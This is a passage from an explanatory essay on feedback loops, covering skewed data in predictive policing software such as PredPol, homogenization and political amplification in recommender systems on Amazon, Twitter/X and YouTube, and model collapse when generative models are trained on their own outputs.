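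Officers may also ignore corrected predictions. In the experiment in *All Cops Are Bayesian*, police officers saw crime reports and reporting rates for different neighborhoods and earned rewards for identifying which had more crime. Their accuracy was 36 percentage points lower when they had to adjust for the reporting rates, and a third of them ignored the rates entirely. An algorithm that made the adjustment did not improve their predictions, because the officers who neglected reporting rates overrode its advice.

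### Skewed reports without any patrols

Reporting rates differ between neighborhoods, so a model can misjudge where crime is highest even if its training data excludes incidents that police discover themselves. Suppose one district has 100 burglaries and residents report 30% of them, while another has 60 and residents report 70%. The police database then contains 30 burglaries from the first district and 42 from the second, so the district with fewer burglaries appears to have more.

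Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated this problem using survey data on victimization and reporting in the districts of Bogotá, Colombia. Predicted hot spots shifted from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts with high reporting and high or medium crime. Following these predictions would lead to too much policing in some districts and too little in others. Because the simulation included no patrols, and therefore no feedback, the skew came entirely from the reports, and filtering discovered incidents would not have reduced it.

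This also weakens a common defense of PredPol, that it relied mainly on crimes the public reported. Using reported crimes protects against the patrol loop, but the reports can also be skewed, and the software would reproduce that skew in its predictions.

### PredPol against hot-spot maps in Baltimore

Police sent patrols to high-crime areas long before they had prediction software, so a fair test should compare PredPol with the older methods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol in Baltimore with two versions of hot-spot mapping, one using the past month of crimes and the other the past year. Hot-spot mapping places a small bell curve on the map at each past crime and adds the curves together.

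The simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019. Each day, a method assigned officers to neighborhoods, and each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there. The next day's predictions used the detected crimes. The researchers ran each method 20 times in eight settings, which combined three choices:

- 40 officers or 400
- detected crimes only, or also a random 40% of all crimes to stand in for residents' reports
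- all types of crime, or aggravated assault only

Police detected the largest share of crimes with PredPol in seven of the eight settings. To measure fairness, the researchers divided each neighborhood's share of police by its share of crime and compared the averages for Black and white neighborhoods. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in six settings. It also spread police most evenly over individual neighborhoods in six settings, while the one-month map was the least even in all eight. The margins were often small. When the researchers repeated the simulations with other reporting rates, PredPol's racial gap was on average about 10% smaller than that of the one-year map and 5% smaller than that of the one-month map.

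PredPol's lead tended to shrink, however. Inequality between neighborhoods grew over time in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map and in three with the one-year map. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. Semsar and colleagues warn that PredPol could do worse than hot-spot mapping in the long run, which is plausible, but they simulated only 300 days. Which method's racial skew grew fastest also depended on the reporting rate. The slow change in the one-year map fits the urn model, where a larger stock of old data dilutes each new incident. PredPol also had a year of data, but its formula gives recent crimes more weight.

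The direction of the skew depended on the type of crime. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods over time. When it used all types of crime, they shifted toward white neighborhoods in most settings, and most of the neighborhoods it overpoliced most often, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, were white. Black neighborhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. The most likely reason for the difference is that white neighborhoods made up a much larger share of the highest-crime areas in the initial records for all crimes than in those for assaults. Feedback amplifies whatever differences the records contain, and these don't always favor the same neighborhoods as in Oakland.

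"Fairer" here means closer to recorded crime. The simulation treats Baltimore's police database as a complete list of crimes, so a method that follows skewed records would score well. It also assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, which the surveys from Bogotá contradict, and that police presence never prevents a crime.

### What happened on actual patrols

In a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a map of 20 squares each day. A random draw decided whether PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst chose the squares, and the officers didn't know which. The algorithm was designed to predict burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles. At an average level of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too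 imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on the trial's algorithm days and analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm and had ties to the company. Across the three divisions, the racial makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the mapped squares, arrests and recorded crime were both about twice as high on algorithm days. The Southwest division, for example, had 208 arrests in the squares on algorithm days and 102 on analyst days. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions, but in the third they were 8.5% on algorithm days and 14.9% on analyst days.

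This is evidence against the idea that the algorithm immediately made arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. The evidence is weaker for the squares themselves, where there were few arrests. In the Southwest squares, Black people were 70% of those arrested on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. With so few cases, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a 4-point drop to a 17-point rise. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes could also hide a problem, because if officers record more of what they see in a flagged square, both numbers go up.

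The trial could not have detected a feedback loop. Both kinds of maps drew on the same department's records, so anything officers logged on an algorithm day could also influence the analysts' later maps. The trial lasted only 167 to 239 days, depending on the division, and the crimes it targeted were mostly reported by victims. Brantingham and colleagues also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest, and they could not say whether arrests were biased to begin with. Because the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, it would have found no difference if both sent officers to the wrong places in the same way.

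### The same squares with and without patrols

Jabri came closer to measuring how a flag from the software changes what happens in a square. On November 20, 2019, the jurisdiction in that study, which has more than a million residents, added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the squares on officers' maps. The software kept running the old formula, but officers couldn't see the results. Jabri could therefore compare squares flagged by the old formula that officers saw with those they didn't see, while controlling for past crime.

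The results below are per 1,000 squares per shift.

| Type of incident | Average in flagged squares | Estimated effect of showing officers the square |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| Calls about shots fired | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 (weak evidence) |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, and it did not seem to move to neighboring squares. A model trained on those crimes would receive negative feedback, because sending police to a square lowers its later numbers. Shots-fired calls rose, probably because officers heard more shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. PredPol used both kinds of data in this jurisdiction, so patrols lowered some of its inputs and raised others. It did not use traffic incidents, but a model that did would risk the kind of loop Lum and Isaac described, since officers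 decide which drivers to stop.

Flagging a square reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crimes in and around it, but had no clear effect on such arrests of Black people. The racial disparity grew mainly because fewer white people were arrested. Weaker evidence suggests that arrests of Black people for traffic incidents rose. Jabri interprets these patterns as a sign that flagging a square worsens unequal enforcement.

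This is the most direct field evidence of a wider racial gap, though it comes from one place and a draft paper. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went and inferred their presence from the maps. The study also measured only the immediate effect of flagging a square, not the effects of many rounds of retraining. Neither this study nor the Los Angeles trial documented the full runaway loop. The evidence supports some of the links in that loop, including a change in what police record, but contradicts the assumption that more patrols always mean more recorded crime.

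### What became of PredPol

The Markup (2021) pointed out that independent checks of the software were rare because companies that sold such programs did not release their raw data. Even Lum and Isaac had run the published algorithm themselves, without any of the predictions that police departments received. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

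In 2023, The Markup compared 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. But any method will have a low success rate when it has to name a small square and a single shift. In Jabri's data, flagged squares averaged 9.3 serious crimes per 1,000 shifts, compared with 1.7 across all squares that the software had flagged at least once in three years. PredPol could thus pick out places with several times the usual risk and still be wrong about 99% of the time. The Plainfield figure is a good reason to doubt that the patrols were worth the officers' time, but it can't show whether another method would have done better.

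Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, after SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, took over its engineers and some of its technology. SoundThinking sells its own patrol software, ResourceRouter, which uses location-based crime data to direct officers (*ResourceRouter Datasheet*, 2023). Police in South Bend, Indiana, use it, and SoundThinking says the number of agencies using it has more than doubled. There seems to be no independent count of how many police departments use such software in 2026, and no public test of ResourceRouter comparable to the Los Angeles trial.

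## Recommender systems and what people would have seen otherwise

A recommender system chooses which films, products, songs or posts to show each person, usually by predicting what that person will watch, buy or click on. Just as police discover crimes only where they patrol, a platform can record clicks only on items that people have come across. The loop has four steps:

1. The system scores the available items for each user and ranks them.
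2. Users see the top of the list and choose largely from there.
3. The platform logs their choices.
4. The developer retrains the system on the log, which changes the next ranking.

If a user never clicked on a song, they may have disliked it or never seen it, and the developer can't tell which from a log of clicks alone. Clicks are ambiguous too, because people click more on whatever comes first, as the experiment with swapped Google results showed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, use the term algorithmic confounding for this problem, in which the developer treats choices as evidence of taste although earlier recommendations influenced them.

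Users can also ignore recommendations and find things through friends, search engines or links. Much of the disagreement about recommender systems is about how often users do this and what they would choose.

### Concentration, similarity and narrowing

People often use the same name for three different effects. Popular items can gain a larger share of everything people consume, users can become more alike, and the range of things one person consumes can narrow.

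Suppose four listeners each play only one band, and each plays a different one. A recommender then leads all four to give half their plays to a fifth band. Each listener now plays two bands instead of one, so individual variety has risen. But the listeners have become more alike, and one band now has half of all plays.

A recommender can also narrow what each person hears without changing each genre's overall share of plays. Suppose two listeners both split their time equally between jazz and folk, until a recommender leads one to play only jazz and the other only folk. The two no longer have any listening in common, but jazz and folk each still get half the plays.

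Researchers usually measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when one of many items gets nearly all the consumption. They often measure the similarity between two people with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items both have consumed by the number at least one has consumed. In the example with the four listeners, the index for any pair rises from 0 to 1/3.

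### Simulated users with fixed tastes

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one item they had not picked before. Users knew almost exactly how much they would like each item, but they also favored items higher in the list. The tenth item had to look 6.3 times as good as the first for a user to prefer it.

The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender, based on overall popularity, item attributes, the choices of a user's friends, or patterns in everyone's past choices. For comparison, they tested a random order and an ideal recommender that knew each user's true tastes. They ran ten rounds without recommendations, then retrained the systems in each of the next 90.

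Users' choices overlapped more under all four common recommenders than under the ideal one. The overlap kept growing with further retraining, without a matching gain in how much users liked what they got. When the researchers trained each system only once, the extra overlap was slight and soon disappeared, so most of the homogenization came from repeated retraining.

Users who got less out of the system generally overlapped more with the user most similar to them. The "decreases utility" in the paper's title means a loss relative to the ideal recommender, which no company could build, and not that users would have been better off without recommendations. Homogenization was also distinct from concentration in the simulation. The recommender that used patterns in past choices made users about as similar as the one that used item attributes, but it distributed consumption more unequally across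 items.

In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the logged choices to correct for the influence of past recommendations, much like the correction for patrols in the policing model. This made users less alike and made them like their items more.

### Popular films and a minority of users

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films on MovieLens. They ran three recommenders for 20 rounds. In each round, simulated users accepted some of the recommended films and were more likely to accept those near the top of the list. The researchers then added the accepted films to the users' profiles.

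The average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three recommenders, and the share of the catalog that appeared in anyone's recommendations fell. The researchers explain this with a calculation. Suppose the average rating in the data belongs to a film with 500 ratings, while the recommended films average 900. If choices from the recommendations make up a tenth of the enlarged dataset, the average popularity rises to 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 900 = 540. The next recommender then learns from data weighted more heavily toward popular films. The argument works only if the recommended films are always more popular than the average in the data they came from, which the researchers assume.

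Women were 28% of the users and gave 25% of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, the genre mix in women's profiles moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's did. It also moved closer to the initial average for all users, which mostly reflected men's ratings. Mansoury and colleagues conclude that the loop has a stronger effect on the minority group.

Profile size may explain part of that difference. Women started with an average of 144 ratings each and men with 174, so the same number of added films would change a woman's profile more. The simulated users also accepted films according to their rank, whether or not the films suited them, so some drift was inevitable. The researchers note that the system's record of people's tastes changed, but their actual tastes could have stayed the same.

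### More varied shoppers, more concentrated sales

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers across 1,561 product categories. It simulates another 24 months of shopping and retrains the recommenders every month. An adoption rate determines how often customers choose from a list of 20 recommended categories instead of choosing on their own.

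For the two recommenders that differed most, the table compares customers who always followed the recommendations with customers who never did.

| Measure | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of each customer's purchases | −11% | −35% |
| Variety of all purchases combined | −28% | little change |
| Similarity between customers | +110% | −33% |

LightGCN and NeuMF both made individual purchases more even, but only LightGCN concentrated total sales and made customers more alike. It recommended only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven systems tested, so in this simulation a company could have avoided concentration without giving up accuracy.

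"Individual variety" here means only how evenly a customer spreads purchases across the categories they bought. The researchers measured it by calculating a Gini coefficient for each customer, leaving out categories the customer never bought. Someone who buys coffee ten times and nothing else scores 0, the same as someone who buys one item from each of ten categories. The measure therefore can't show by itself whether people buy more kinds of things.

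In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers tested eight recommenders on Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm. Customers who followed recommendations more often again tended to spread their consumption more evenly, although the effect was small for Amazon. But when the researchers tracked each simulation month by month, individual variety fell at every adoption rate, so they call the gain in variety illusory.

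The two results use different baselines. A customer who follows recommendations can end up with less variety than at the start but more than they would have had without the recommendations. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the recommender. Variety fell in much the same way whatever the adoption rate, so recommendations are unlikely to be the main cause. Part of the fall may come from how variety is measured. After a few purchases, most customers have bought each item once, which counts as perfectly even, and repeat purchases then make the totals uneven.

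The effects on total sales were clearer. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. On Last.fm the changes were mild, and a simple method that recommends items similar to those a user already consumes produced the most variety, both for individuals and overall. The most popular music on Last.fm grew because existing listeners played it more, and it gained almost no new listeners.

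### How the simulated people choose

These results depend heavily on how the simulated people choose. Even without recommendations, the shoppers in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation choose from a set made up of 40% bestsellers, 40% products they have often bought before and 20% random products that are new to them. This baseline is already weighted toward popular and familiar products, so a recommender has less room to push shoppers further toward them. If the simulated shoppers tried new products more often on their own, the same recommender could appear to reduce individual variety.

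In Chaney and colleagues' model, users never choose the same item twice, so they can't keep returning to one favorite. In Mansoury and colleagues' model, users accept films by rank alone, which gives the recommender more influence than it would have over people who often reject its suggestions. None of the models includes prices or advertising. Chaney and colleagues also keep tastes fixed, whereas in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, past purchases, including recommended ones, affect what shoppers later choose on their own.

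Real-world evidence on variety is also mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, in which recommendations made each customer's purchases more varied but total sales less varied. They also cite two studies of Spotify that associated recommendations with less varied listening.

### Twitter's chronological control group

On a real platform, researchers can use another feed as the baseline. From 2016, Twitter kept a newest-first timeline for a control group of 1% of its users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. Most of the research team worked for Twitter.

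They counted how many users in each group saw at least one tweet from a politician or party on a given day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second. Since the ranked group was four times as large, they calculated

amplification = reach in the ranked group / (4 × reach in the control group) − 1

A result of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means that ranking doubled it.

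The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. It boosted the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one in every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Conservatives' reach by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In the United Kingdom, the increases were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Compared with the newest-first timeline, ranking therefore raised the Canadian Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals' by 87% (2.67 / 1.43 − 1), and the UK Conservatives' reach relative to Labour's by 30%.

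Ranking generally gave far-left and far-right parties a smaller boost than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to the common belief that social media ranking favors extremes. For US news, Huszár and colleagues sorted sources by political leaning using ratings from two organizations. Ranking favored the most right-leaning sources slightly over the most left-leaning ones, but the overall pattern depended on which ratings they used.

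### Why parties and politicians gave different answers

When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician, they found no significant link between amplification and party. Some politicians reached five times as many people with ranking as without it, while others reached fewer. This is consistent with the party results, because a party's reach counts each user only once, however many of its politicians that user sees.

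In an invented example, two parties have two politicians each. Each politician reaches 100 users in the newest-first timeline and 200 in the ranked timeline, so each one's amplification is 100%.

| | Users reached without ranking | Users reached with ranking | Party amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 200 (no shared audience) | 300 (100 shared) | 50% |
| Party B | 100 (same audience) | 300 (100 shared) | 200% |

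Party B gains more because its two politicians used to reach the same people and now reach different ones. Very active politicians with large audiences also count for more in the party figure, while the individual comparison gives every politician equal weight.

The party figure is more relevant to whether ranking shows more voters at least some tweets from one side. The individual figures provide no evidence that a typical politician gets a bigger boost for belonging to one party, and they are the more relevant measure for that question. The cause of the difference between parties can't be determined from either measure. Twitter's models predicted likes, replies and retweets, so the difference could come from how each party's politicians tweeted or how their followers reacted.

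Algorithms also influenced what the control group saw. Its members still received suggestions of accounts to follow, and they saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had found and retweeted. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a 2025 study of Twitter in February 2023, gives an idea of how much retweets can add to a feed. Participants' newest-first feeds contained posts from about 7,400 accounts that they followed and 4,800 that they didn't.

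### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Twitter's experiment measured what people saw, but not whether it changed their minds. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a study of X (formerly Twitter) run without the company's involvement. In summer 2023, they paid US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. For some participants, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed.

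| Type of post or account | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| News organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm increased the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal posts, though liberal posts remained about twice as common in these participants' feeds. The largest change was a drop in posts from news organizations. The chronological baseline probably contributes to that drop, since it favors accounts that post often, as many news outlets do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) also found that news outlets were much more dominant in Twitter's chronological timeline than in its ranked one.

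About 1,200 participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Among them, those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. On a combined index of political attitudes, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). They did not become more attached to a party or more hostile to the other side.

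Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect among the roughly 3,800 people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Among participants who shared their account names and started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts after they switch the algorithm off, so its earlier influence remains.

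Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from those who kept the default and react differently to the same posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The effects were small, most participants reported their own compliance, and the results apply to one platform in one summer. X could also have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling anyone.

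This asymmetry may explain why earlier experiments found little effect. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. This changed the political content they saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), other Meta experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or reshared posts also failed to reduce polarization. These experiments changed the feeds of people who had already used the platforms' algorithms, as did the half of the X experiment that found no effect.

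*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) also points out that the chronological feed in Meta's experiment still contained posts that other users had found through algorithmic recommendations and then reshared. A trial that changes the feed for a small share of users can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. The effect of a chronological feed may also depend on when researchers measure it. In a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), such a feed increased engagement in about a third of the months, although the algorithmic feed was more engaging in the X experiment.

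Gauthier and colleagues describe an independent experiment that did affect hostility between parties. It used a browser extension to rerank X's algorithmic feed, moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity up or down. Because its baseline was X's own ranked feed, it tested the effect of one type of post, while Gauthier and colleagues tested the feed as X had designed it.

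### The amplification paradox

Studies of YouTube seem to contradict each other. In some audits, automated accounts that follow the site's recommendations reach increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. But records of what real people watch suggest that they find most extreme videos in other ways, such as through subscriptions and links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask why an algorithm that favors extreme content would not drive its consumption.

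A simple model had 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right topics had 75 videos each and appealed strongly to only a few users. The recommender suggested 20 videos at a time, based on what the ten most similar users had watched. It had no information about politics.

In the first simulation, users picked at random from the recommendations, like the automated accounts in an audit. Wherever they started, the recommender showed them more and more far-left and far-right videos. For users who started with one far-right video, the share of far-right recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick videos they would enjoy. Users who started in the center rarely chose extreme videos, and the recommender rarely showed them any.

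Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the recommender amplified a topic by comparing each user's choices with what the same user would have picked by taste from the entire catalog. If a user would have picked left-wing videos 25% of the time but picked them 50% of the time with the recommender, the recommender amplified them. By this standard, it reduced the consumption of extreme videos on average. Even users who liked extreme videos watched fewer of them than they would have picked by taste.

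Specifying both the users and the baseline resolves the paradox. An audit shows what the system offers someone who accepts any recommendation, while watching records show what people with preferences accept, so both can be accurate. The explanation has little to do with politics, since the model would treat videos about Japanese carpentry the same way if they appealed to equally few people.

The model can't establish that YouTube reduces the reach of extreme content. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested only one set of parameters and compare their result to an existence proof, which shows only that such an explanation is possible. Their baseline is also unrealistic, because nobody can choose from a complete catalog. Without recommendations, most people would rely on search, friends and links, and might never discover a niche video they would have enjoyed. Some would watch fewer extreme videos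 than in the baseline, so a recommender that reduces viewing of extreme videos relative to the baseline could still increase it relative to having no recommendations.

The model also treats tastes as fixed, so it excludes by assumption the main worry about radicalization, that watching extreme videos makes people want more of them. The viewing records have a related gap, because a video opened through a subscription looks like a free choice even if a recommendation introduced the viewer to the channel months earlier. The X experiment found this kind of influence on whom people follow. It could happen on YouTube too, though the experiment can't show how often it does there.

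### Whether "the algorithm" has one effect

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lum and Lazovich argue that a platform's algorithm is the whole system, including but not limited to the model that ranks the main feed. An earlier step selects the posts for that model to rank, and other models suggest accounts to follow, order search results and detect abusive posts. Employees add rules, such as a limit on consecutive posts from the same person. All of these affect what users see and therefore whom they follow, which determines much of what appears in the feed.

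Testing the ranking model alone can therefore be misleading. Suppose account suggestions double the number of conservative accounts that people follow, and ranking then doubles how often each of those accounts appears. Exposure to conservative accounts rises fourfold, but a comparison with a chronological feed of followed accounts shows only the doubling from ranking. If ranking instead halved each account's appearances, the same comparison would show suppression, even though total exposure would be the same as without either component. Similarly, in one version of Lum and Lazovich's simulation, accounts that had received a large boost in the past and still received a small one appeared to be at a disadvantage.

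The X experiment provides field evidence for this argument. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm for seven weeks ended up with different chronological feeds too. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (60% in relative terms) than in the chronological feeds of those who had not switched. The algorithm had therefore changed the baseline that researchers would use to measure its effects.

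The problem is smaller for Twitter's control group, whose members had never had a ranked timeline. Ranking in their own timelines could not have affected whom they followed, although account suggestions, search results and other people's retweets still could have. People in the ranked group had up to four years to follow accounts they noticed because of ranking. Huszár and colleagues' comparison therefore includes some of the long-term effect that a short experiment on existing users would miss.

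Lum and Lazovich are right that the effect of one component isn't the effect of the system, but component tests are still useful. A company that wants to know what will happen if it changes its ranking model next month needs to test that model with people's current follow lists, however those lists came about. It would be wrong, though, to treat the result as a measure of the platform's total effect.

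Lum and Lazovich doubt that any neutral baseline exists, so they suggest doing without one. A platform could report how many people saw harmful posts. To assess fairness between groups, it could report how unequally it distributes attention and how satisfied users are with what they see. These figures would be easier to obtain than an estimate of what the world would be like without the platform. However, a high view count shows only that a post went viral, not that the system amplified it.

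## Models trained on their own outputs

Platforms retrain recommenders on what people chose after seeing earlier suggestions. Developers can also train a text or image generator on an earlier model's output, with no human choice in between. They may do so on purpose, because good human data is scarce, or by accident, because the web data they collect already contains generated text and images. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can follow when successive models learn this way.

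### How variety disappears by chance

The simplest case is the earlier bag of six red and four blue marbles, refilled each round to match ten random draws. The average share of red stays at 60%, but the average variety falls. One measure of variety is p(1 − p), where p is the share of red. It is 0.25 for an even split and 0 when only one color is left.

If n is the number of draws, the share in the next bag, p′, has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The average of p′² is therefore p² + p(1 − p)/n, which gives

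average of p′(1 − p′) = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p) × (1 − 1/n)

With ten marbles, the average variety shrinks by a tenth each round. It falls from 0.24 to 0.216 after one round and to 0.084 after ten, halving in about 7 rounds. Halving takes 693 rounds with 1,000 marbles and about 693,000 with a million.

Rare categories usually disappear first. A category expected to appear once in the next sample has a 37% chance of being missing, however large the sample is. If it is expected to appear five times, the chance falls to 0.7%. A huge dataset therefore protects common patterns much better than a fact that only a few pages mention. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves that the losses continue until only one category is left.

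The same thing happens to a bell curve. Suppose a model learns a mean and a variance from n numbers and generates n new numbers, from which the next model learns. If each model calculates the variance as the average squared distance from its sample's own mean, the variance shrinks on average by the same factor of 1 − 1/n per round, because a sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one. Meanwhile the mean wanders, and each run ends at a single number. Across many runs, those numbers have the same mean and variance as the original data, so the change is random drift.

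Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which corrects the shrinkage on average. Shumailov and colleagues and *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) both prove that the variance in an individual run still falls to zero with probability 1. The average stays constant only because the variance becomes enormous in a few increasingly rare runs.

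### Errors that larger samples don't fix

Real models also make errors that push in the same direction in every run. Shumailov and colleagues describe two kinds: a model may be too simple for its data, or the training procedure may miss the best fit even when data are unlimited. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two equal peaks puts the most probability in the gap between them. Such errors don't always reduce variety, and in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* they slowed the loss of variety.

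Truncated sampling reduces variance when models are trained on their own outputs. Many developers set their generators to favor typical outputs in this way because these tend to look better. In Alemohammad and colleagues' bell-curve version of the training process, a setting λ multiplies the variance of the generated numbers. If λ is 0.7, the average variance falls to 17% of its original value in five rounds, regardless of sample size.

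Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, make a picture by removing noise in steps, and they usually stop just short of the end because the last steps are numerically unstable. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that this leftover noise alone causes a systematic shift in the outputs, even if every model learns perfectly. If 10% of each round's training data is fresh, the outputs settle at a blend of copies of the original distribution, each blurred a different number of times, with an average of ten. Fine detail fades fastest, and the blend approaches pure noise as the share of fresh data approaches zero. In theory, developers can stop the errors from building up by ending the process closer to the last step with each new generation of models.

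### The first experiments

Shumailov and colleagues ran their language model experiments on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next generation of the model on this generated text.

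In one version, later generations trained on no original text. The paper gives the resulting loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. In the other version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance degraded only slightly.

Unusual text disappeared first. Later models produced more of the sequences that were highly probable under the first model, but also a growing number of strange ones that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with church architecture, generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. A penalty on repetition didn't help, and perplexity roughly doubled.

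This experiment is weaker evidence for drift than the paper's mathematics suggests. The models generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step. This is closer to argmax prediction than to sampling and favors typical text in every run, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss would have occurred with ordinary sampling.

In a paper first released in 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues measured separately how realistic generated images were and how much of the real data's variety they covered. They trained one kind of generator on photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits, then trained each new generation from scratch on generated images. With unbiased sampling, both realism and variety declined. Faint cross-hatching in the first generation's faces grew more visible with each generation, and by the tenth the digits were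 illegible. With sampling biased toward typical outputs, the digits stayed realistic, but their variety shrank until the model produced little more than one version of each digit.

One study compared three ways of training successive generations of image models. The models deteriorated fastest when each generation trained only on synthetic images. Adding the same fixed set of real images every time delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Quality and variety held up only when each generation's training data included enough new real images.

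### Replacing the data or adding to it

Both teams mostly discarded each generation's output after training the next model on it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers are more likely to add new data to what they already have. Meta, for example, trained the first version of Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion.

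Researchers trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. When they replaced the previous training data with each model's stories, error on the original stories rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to the existing data instead, error stayed level or fell. The larger dataset doesn't explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the data with an equally large set of purely synthetic stories.

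A simple regression model explains why. Each round of synthetic data adds new noise. When data accumulates, the ith batch is only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds 1/i² as much squared error as it would when training on that batch alone. The table gives the error relative to the first model's.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with an equally large synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
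| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulated error can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first model's.

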